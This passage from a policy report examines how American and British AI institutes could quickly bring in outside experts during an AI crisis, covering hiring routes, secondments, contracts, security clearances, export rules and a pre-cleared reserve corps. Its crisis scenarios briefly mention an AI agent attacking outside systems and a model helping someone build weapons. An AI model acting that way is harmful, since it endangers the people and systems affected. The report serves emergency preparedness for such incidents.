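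| Schedule A, faculty | University teachers and researchers on the faculty | 130 working days a year | Weeks or months |

Expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months in ordinary times. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks the critical-need route could take days, but nobody seems to have tested this with a large group of AI experts. If an agency suddenly wanted forty people, its personnel office might be able to process only five a week. Anyone who needed a security clearance would face a separate wait.

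**Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments.** A university can lend a researcher to an agency and pay all, some or none of the salary. Lawyers on both sides must work on each new agreement, which might take a few days or a couple of weeks. The lender must also prove its eligibility once, and other agencies can then rely on the result. METR and Redwood Research would probably qualify, but AI companies and independent researchers do not. A laboratory scientist could also join CAISI this way, and the Energy Department's rules for outside work would not apply.

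An agency can sign an agreement to borrow a researcher before a crisis and call on them only when it needs them. But the lending institution can end the assignment at any time, and a university might do so if the crisis came in the middle of term or affected its own computers.

An agency can appoint a specialist from anywhere, including a company, as an expert or consultant. Pay is capped at about $163,000 a year on the 2025 scale, but an expert can waive it and keep drawing a salary from their usual employer. An appointee can't do work that the agency's regular employees do, or fill in when it is short of staff. This is a serious drawback for CAISI, because its regular employees test AI models and it would need a surge when it had too few of them. The agency would have to describe the job narrowly, for example as advice on one model's internal workings.

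**Schedule A** lets agencies fill posts without the usual competitive examination. The critical-need version fits an emergency best because its appointees may do regular employees' work. They can serve up to 30 days in any 12 months, plus 30 more if the work is still essential. That would have covered the entire outside investigation at OpenAI. The faculty version lasts longer and doesn't require an agreement with the university.

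The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can create new Schedule A hiring authorities without asking Congress. The White House has already told OPM to build a reserve of vetted AI experts, and a Schedule A authority for AI emergencies would naturally complement it.

An agency can also designate most of these people as special government employees, a status that eases some ethics rules, if it expects them to work no more than 130 days in a year. Unlike regular federal staff, they can collect a normal salary from an outside employer for the days they work for the government. However, someone with shares in OpenAI can't investigate OpenAI, because the criminal law against working on matters that affect one's own finances still applies.

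A former government employee can never represent anyone else before the government on a specific matter they worked on. MIT's lawyers interpret this to mean that a researcher who was substantially involved in a matter for the government can't work on it after returning to the university. Their reading may be too cautious, but a professor who had spent years studying a model might refuse to investigate it for the government if they couldn't work on it afterwards.

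### The British routes

AISI is part of a government department, so it can ask another part of government, such as the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, for help without a contract. Departments are all legally part of the Crown and can't sue one another, so they generally record such arrangements in a memorandum and transfer the money. This is simpler than the American process, though the laboratory's managers still have to agree to release people.

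For outside help, the Procurement Act 2023 allows a department to award a contract directly, without competition, in cases of extreme and unavoidable urgency. The department must publish a notice first, but it can skip the waiting period that normally follows an award. It can't have caused the urgency or been able to foresee it, which is awkward for AISI because its job is to foresee AI emergencies. AISI could argue that nobody could have predicted the date or the particular model, and a court might well accept that. But officials may be nervous about using this route, because some of the contracts for protective equipment that British ministers awarded without competition during the pandemic ended up in court.

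The Act's provision for known risks is more promising. If a department names a risk when it first advertises a contract, it can change the contract when that risk occurs, as long as the value doesn't rise by more than half. AISI could therefore name the serious failure of a frontier model as a known risk in its ordinary testing contracts. It could then add up to £1 million of work to a £2 million contract without a new competition.

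AISI could also change its existing grants. Because it already has terms with each university, pausing a project or moving its deadlines would take only a short variation signed by both sides. But a grant pays for the recipient's own research. If AISI used the money to direct a team's daily work and keep the results, it would be buying a service, and the procurement rules would apply. It would be safer to pause the grant and pay for the emergency work under a small separate contract.

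Secondment is the nearest British equivalent of an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment. The university continues to employ the researcher, AISI directs the work, and AISI usually reimburses some or all of the salary. The researcher would have to accept AISI's rules on secrets and conflicts of interest. If AISI and a university had already agreed on a standard secondment agreement, they would only need to add a name, a start date and a salary.

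### What an institute can sign in advance

An institute can't know which model will fail, but it can settle most of the legal terms beforehand.

Under the 2024 memorandum, lawyers at NIST and the Energy Department would have to negotiate any agreement needed to protect a company's secrets, possibly while the company's own lawyers were negotiating too. Using temporary federal employees is simpler, because the Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for them to reveal a company's confidential information. Contractors and university teams need a written agreement. CAISI could start by asking each AI developer to approve a standard one now, along with a list of institutions whose staff may sign it.

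Liability also depends on the route. If a temporary federal employee gives careless advice, the injured party generally has to sue the government instead of the individual. Researchers on Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments have the same protection, but a university working under contract does not. Agencies generally can't promise to cover unlimited losses, because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. They can cap the university's liability in the contract or pay for insurance. A university concerned about liability may find it easier to lend a professor than to sign a contract.

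Payment is the easiest part to settle. Under a "zero-hour" retainer, an agency would pay experts only for training and call-outs. If forty experts trained for five days a year at an illustrative $1,500 a day, CAISI would pay $300,000, or 3% of its budget. Calling all of them out for ten working days would cost another $600,000. The call-out money is harder to arrange than the retainer because CAISI would have to hold it all year in case of a crisis. If no crisis came by the end of the federal financial year in September, managers would be tempted to spend it on something else.

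Universities and investigators are most likely to disagree with the government and the company over publication. A standard agreement could be narrower than OpenAI's, which let the company remove anything non-public. It could give a company five days to object, limit its objections to trade secrets and security risks, and allow the authors to mark every deletion. Many universities refuse any contract that restricts publication, partly because American export rules treat openly published research more leniently. Some have separate laboratories that accept such work, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins. An institute could send secret material to those laboratories and ask ordinary departments to work on open-weight models.

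### Why agencies rarely do it

These documents are not difficult to write, but they take months of lawyers' time, and the benefit may come years later under a different director. CAISI has had several directors in 2026 and has little money to spare, so standby agreements are probably not anyone's top priority.

Officials also take a greater risk by using special powers than by neglecting them. The Federal Trade Commission had only nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021, but its inspector general still audited the programme and warned that it had no documented way of finding candidates. An auditor is much less likely to ask why an agency has no experts on call. Personnel staff also tend to be slow and cautious with hiring routes they rarely use.

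Outside institutions also have reasons to be wary of agreeing to terms before a crisis. A university gives up some control over its staff for an occasional fee, and a company may not want to promise its records before it knows what they will contain. Each side can reasonably prefer to wait until it knows what the crisis is, but by then it will have much less time to negotiate.

FEMA's advance contracts survive partly because hurricanes come every year, so officials soon notice a contract that doesn't work. An AI institute could get some of the same practice by placing one small, real order a year with each laboratory, university and company on its list, and recording how long each signature takes.

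## Security clearances and nationality rules

A university can sign a prepared contract in a day, but its researchers cannot see classified information until they have security clearances, which in the United States only citizens can get. In some crises, these requirements would exclude more outside experts than the hiring rules would.

### What each clearance allows

Governments classify information by how much harm a leak could do. In the United States, leaking Secret information could seriously damage national security, and leaking Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. The Energy Department has its own clearances, L and Q, because a separate law protects nuclear weapons information, known as Restricted Data. The main British clearances are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV).

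| Clearance | Country | What the holder may see |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | US | Secret information |
| Top Secret | US | Top Secret information |
| L | US, Energy Department | Secret information, but little about nuclear weapons design |
| Q | US, Energy Department | Top Secret information and Restricted Data |
| SC | UK | SECRET material, and occasionally TOP SECRET under supervision |
| DV | UK | TOP SECRET material regularly |

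A clearance makes somebody eligible to see classified information, but an official still has to decide that they need to see a particular document. Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which covers intelligence sources and methods, requires approval beyond an American clearance. If spies stole a model's weights, much of what the government knew about the spies would probably be SCI.

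### How long clearances take in 2026

In November 2025, the Institute for Law & AI estimated that a Secret clearance took several months and that a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) took at least six months, and often a year or more.

Official figures for 2026 broadly agree. The government-wide figures below come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting. The contractor figures come from two articles on the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and a later one.

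| Group and period | Cases counted | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole government, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 92 days | 205 days |
| Contractors, October–December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government, January–March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 85 days | 148 days |
| Contractors, latest figures | All | 197 days | 243 days |

The government's targets for clearances are 40 days for the tier that includes Secret and 75 days for the tier that includes Top Secret. In late 2025, contractors waited about nine weeks longer than the government-wide average for a Secret clearance and three weeks longer for a Top Secret clearance. An expert whom CAISI hired as a temporary employee might therefore get a clearance sooner than one who came through a university's contract.

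The older figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Investigations are likely to take longer for people who have lived abroad or have many foreign colleagues, as many AI researchers have. GAO also found that agencies understated how long clearances took in much of the data they reported for 2020 to 2024. The agencies have since corrected their method, so the 2026 figures should be more reliable.

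For contractors, the average Top Secret case now takes 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate (decide whether the results justify a clearance), according to ClearanceJobs. In March an official explained that faster investigations had shifted the backlog to the adjudicators, who had about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases waiting, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security. The government could move a crisis team to the front of this queue, but even if adjudication took only a week, a Top Secret clearance would take 124 days and a Secret one 87. By comparison, OpenAI's outside investigators published their report four weeks after signing their agreement.

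Officials could do more to speed up clearances before a crisis. Two members of the Super Intelligence Force, Jay Clayton and Scott Kupor, are well placed to do this because they are also two of the four leaders of the Performance Accountability Council. Clayton sets vetting policy for people who handle the most sensitive information, so he could probably create a faster route for AI experts.

Britain's vetting agency has generally aimed to finish an SC case in about 25 working days and a DV case in about 95, though in some years it has missed those targets badly. If it met the SC target, AISI could get a professor cleared for SECRET material in about five weeks, compared with about 28 weeks for an American contractor.

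### Shortcuts and what they save

Several American rules let people start work, or see some secrets, before the full process ends.

| Shortcut | Who can use it | What it saves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination | New employees and contractors | They can start in 11 to 24 days on average | Covers starting work, not necessarily seeing secrets |
| Interim clearance | Applicants whose first checks are clean | Several months | Some agencies restrict it heavily |
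| One-time or temporary higher access | People who already have a lower clearance | A second investigation | Specific information, usually for 180 days at most |
| Emergency disclosure | Anyone | The whole process | Needs an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland |
| Transfer of a clearance | People whom another agency has cleared | Most of the process | Can still take weeks or months |

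About 80% of workers start before their vetting is complete, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. CAISI could use preliminary determinations to let academics start work on unclassified logs within a month, while their clearances are being processed.

Interim clearances give earlier access to classified information, but some agencies grant them more often than others. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies add so many restrictions that the clearance is hardly useful. An interim Secret clearance also doesn't cover Restricted Data, so it would not help an expert who had to judge whether a model had revealed how to build a nuclear weapon.

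Emergency disclosure is the only one of these shortcuts that could give an uncleared expert access to secrets on the first day. A 2009 executive order lets an agency head authorise it, but officials have to share as little as possible with as few people as possible. A model helping someone attack hospitals would be a clear threat to life, but the break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have met that test. Agency heads may also hesitate to use the power because a leak by the expert could end their careers.

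Even a laboratory scientist with a Q clearance may be slow to borrow. The Institute for Law & AI heard that transferring a clearance between agencies can take weeks or months, even when the new job needs no higher clearance. The Department of War, by comparison, accepts clearances from elsewhere in the department within about two days. CAISI could avoid the delay by leaving the scientists at Livermore and sending them the material over a classified network, as NEST does with its home teams.

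People with clearances also need a secure facility to work in. Contractors told NISPPAC that accrediting one takes 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at one accrediting organisation. They also complained that the government treats universities like companies when they apply for facility clearances. A professor with a new clearance would therefore usually have to travel to a laboratory or a government building. Under a 2025 law, the Defense Department is piloting shared classified computing that universities and small firms can use without building their own facilities. This could help eventually, but a crisis team would need an account before the crisis began.

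SCI approval can add another delay after the clearance itself. Contractors have complained about this for more than a year, and an Air Force pilot program reportedly cut the processing time by 60–80%. If the Defense Department extended the program, outside experts on its contracts could benefit too, though CAISI is in a different department.

### Citizenship and residence

Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022. Some have since become citizens and others have left the country, so the share among researchers now working in the United States may differ. But if only 41% of an institute's candidates were citizens, the earlier search that began with 60 funded teams and produced four suitable people would produce about three.

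American agencies can occasionally give a non-citizen with rare expertise a limited access authorisation, which covers specific material up to Secret. It excludes Restricted Data and intelligence and requires its own investigation, so it would rarely help in a sudden crisis.

Citizens who apply for a clearance usually get one. An official who oversees appeals told NISPPAC that 98% of clearance decisions are favourable, though that figure leaves out people who never apply because they expect to fail. Agencies apply the rules on past drug use inconsistently, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks this could put off researchers in places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

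Some rules affect foreign researchers even when the work is unclassified. The Energy Department reviews their visits and assignments to its laboratories. Since April 2025, a law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. Early in 2026, news reports described plans at NIST to limit foreign guest researchers to about three years and to restrict their access to laboratories outside working hours. NIST may have changed the plans since. Because CAISI is part of NIST, rules like these could make it harder for CAISI to borrow a foreign postdoc for two weeks.

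British vetting depends more on where someone has lived. Applicants normally need about five years' residence in the UK for SC and ten for DV, although officials can make exceptions. Some posts are open only to British nationals. A French researcher who has lived in London for six years might therefore qualify for SC more easily than a British one who has just returned from eight years in California. Most of the Alignment Project's grant holders abroad would fail the residence test. An American with a US clearance is in a better position because the two governments can vouch for each other's cleared staff.

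### Export rules

Even when nothing is classified, American export rules might prevent a company from sharing technical details with a foreign investigator. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The rules do not count permanent residents as foreign nationals, so a Chinese professor with a green card could see controlled technology despite being ineligible for a clearance.

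It is less clear which details of a frontier model the rules control. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Other controls could still apply to parts of an investigation. For example, a hacking agent's transcripts might contain attack software that needs a licence. American rules exempt some technology shared to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The exemption should cover an engineer repairing the damage, but may not cover an academic studying why the agent attacked.

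Export rules generally exempt published technology, so foreign researchers can examine open-weight models. For a closed model, the company's lawyers might refuse to let foreign nationals see anything until they had checked the rules, which could take days or weeks. The Commerce Department runs both CAISI and the export rules, so it could settle this in advance by exempting investigations that CAISI organises.

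British export law mostly concerns technology that leaves the country. Showing controlled files to a Canadian researcher in Bristol would usually be legal, while emailing them to the same researcher in Toronto might need a licence.

### How much of an investigation has to be secret

Most of the sensitive material in an AI investigation would be a company's trade secrets, such as its weights, logs and training methods. A confidentiality agreement can protect these without a clearance. The three outside researchers at OpenAI worked under an agreement with the company, and apparently none of them needed a clearance to read the transcripts.

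The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It generally could not classify a log on OpenAI's computers just because the contents were alarming, although it could classify its own analysis of a copy. The exception is Restricted Data, a legal category that covers nuclear weapons information. The government has long claimed that this category includes information created by private people, but the courts have never settled the question. If a model gave a user accurate nuclear weapon design details, investigators without a Q clearance might not be allowed to read the most important part of the log.

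The proportion of secret work would depend on the crisis, as this rough division shows.

| Crisis | Work that uncleared experts could do | Work that probably needs a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Spies steal a model's weights | Retrain a legitimate copy to see how easily its safeguards come off | Identify the thief and judge what the thief's government wants |
| Someone uses a model to build a weapon | Measure how often the model answers dangerous questions, using harmless substitutes | Read the real answers and judge how much they helped |
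| An agent attacks outside systems | Read the transcripts, rerun the model and test explanations | Examine any attack on classified networks |

Investigating an incident like the one in July would require few clearances, unless the agents had broken into a classified system. Officials may still classify too much, because nobody gets into trouble for classifying a document unnecessarily. If investigators relied on results from the NSA's classified benchmark for hacking ability, they would have to exclude uncleared experts from that part of the discussion, even though those experts could study the model's behaviour on ordinary computers.

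### Splitting the work

An institute could divide an investigation into an open part for uncleared experts and a secret part for cleared ones. The NNSA and Anthropic divided the work on their nuclear classifier this way.

In a crisis, a small cleared team could turn secret questions into ones that people without clearances can safely work on. If intelligence suggested that a thief wanted to use a stolen model to attack a particular make of power-station controller, the team could ask academics to test the model on several makes, including that one. The academics would return all the results, and the cleared team would pick out the relevant ones. Foreign nationals could take part if the model's developer and the export rules allowed it.

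Cleared people who understand AI are scarce, and this method would require them to spend time writing questions and checking that the questions gave nothing away. With four decoys for every real question, the academics would also do five times as much testing as necessary. That is tolerable if an experiment takes an hour of computing, but wasteful if it requires retraining a large model.

A more serious objection is that investigators often make discoveries by connecting two facts. An interpretability researcher might see a model behave oddly on one kind of software but not know that the thief uses that software. The cleared team might never hear about it because it hadn't asked. BP's rivals had a similar problem in 2010 when they gave advice by telephone without the company's private data. An institute could reduce this risk by giving at least one good AI researcher a clearance and access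 to both sides, but that person would quickly become the bottleneck.

I expect splitting the work between cleared and uncleared people to go well in cases of a misbehaving AI agent, where nearly all the information is open, and fairly well in cases of stolen weights. It would go worst in weapons cases, where an answer's usefulness depends on details that uncleared people can't see.

### A reserve cleared in advance

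The Institute for Law & AI and its partners propose clearing people before a crisis to avoid the wait for clearances. Their National AI Reserve Corps would recruit experts from companies, universities, nonprofits and FFRDCs, and start each person's clearance process when they joined. Members would keep their ordinary jobs until an agency called them up, then serve as special government employees. OPM's planned reserve of vetted experts sounds similar, but "vetted" might mean either that members will already have clearances or only that OPM will have checked their skills and backgrounds.

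The clearances would cost little. A new Top Secret clearance starts at just over $5,000, so clearing 200 members would cost about $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual budget. The extra cases would also hardly affect the queue. Energy Department contractors alone received 2,741 initial Top Secret decisions in the last three months of 2025, according to NISPPAC's figures.

The corps would need a home, and the institute compares four:

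- **The White House** has prestige that might attract experts, but a new president could lose interest in the corps.
- **The Energy Department** has scientists and long experience with outside partners. The institute objects that its main mission is not emergency response, which undersells a department that has run NEST for decades.
- **The Department of Homeland Security** has experience with surge staffing, but several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it.
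- **NIST** understands AI best through CAISI, but CAISI is small and has little experience of crises.

The Energy Department looks like the best choice to manage the clearances and the secure buildings, while CAISI chooses the members and designs the exercises. That would divide responsibility between two departments, which already have to work together under their 2024 memorandum.

Keeping the corps ready would be harder than creating it. A contractor who goes more than 24 months without access to classified information generally needs a new clearance. The institute suggests exercises about twice a year, perhaps alongside the big AI conferences that many members would attend anyway. These could keep members in practice, but conference centres are poorly suited to handling classified information, so at least some exercises would have to take place in secure buildings.

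Many experts may not want to join the corps. Federal pay is far below what AI companies offer, and the institute hopes that employers will make up the difference where the law allows. A clearance also brings lasting obligations, such as reporting foreign travel and contacts, which would be a nuisance for academics with colleagues abroad. Agencies are also supposed to limit clearances to people who need them, and some officials might doubt that a possible future crisis counts as a need. A presidential order making corps membership a sufficient reason would remove that doubt.

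It may be easier to start with people who are already cleared. ExecutiveGov reported that the Energy Department has nearly 121,000 cleared employees under continuous vetting. If one in a thousand could examine a misbehaving agent, that would be about 120 people. Many would be weapons scientists or engineers with little experience with frontier models, but CAISI could train them on open-weight models without waiting for new clearances.

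Any version of the corps would still face the citizenship problem, because its members would need clearances. An institute would therefore want a second list of experts, including foreign nationals, who had signed confidentiality agreements and could work on the unclassified part of an investigation. The two groups could train together so that cleared members learned to turn classified questions into ones their foreign colleagues could answer.
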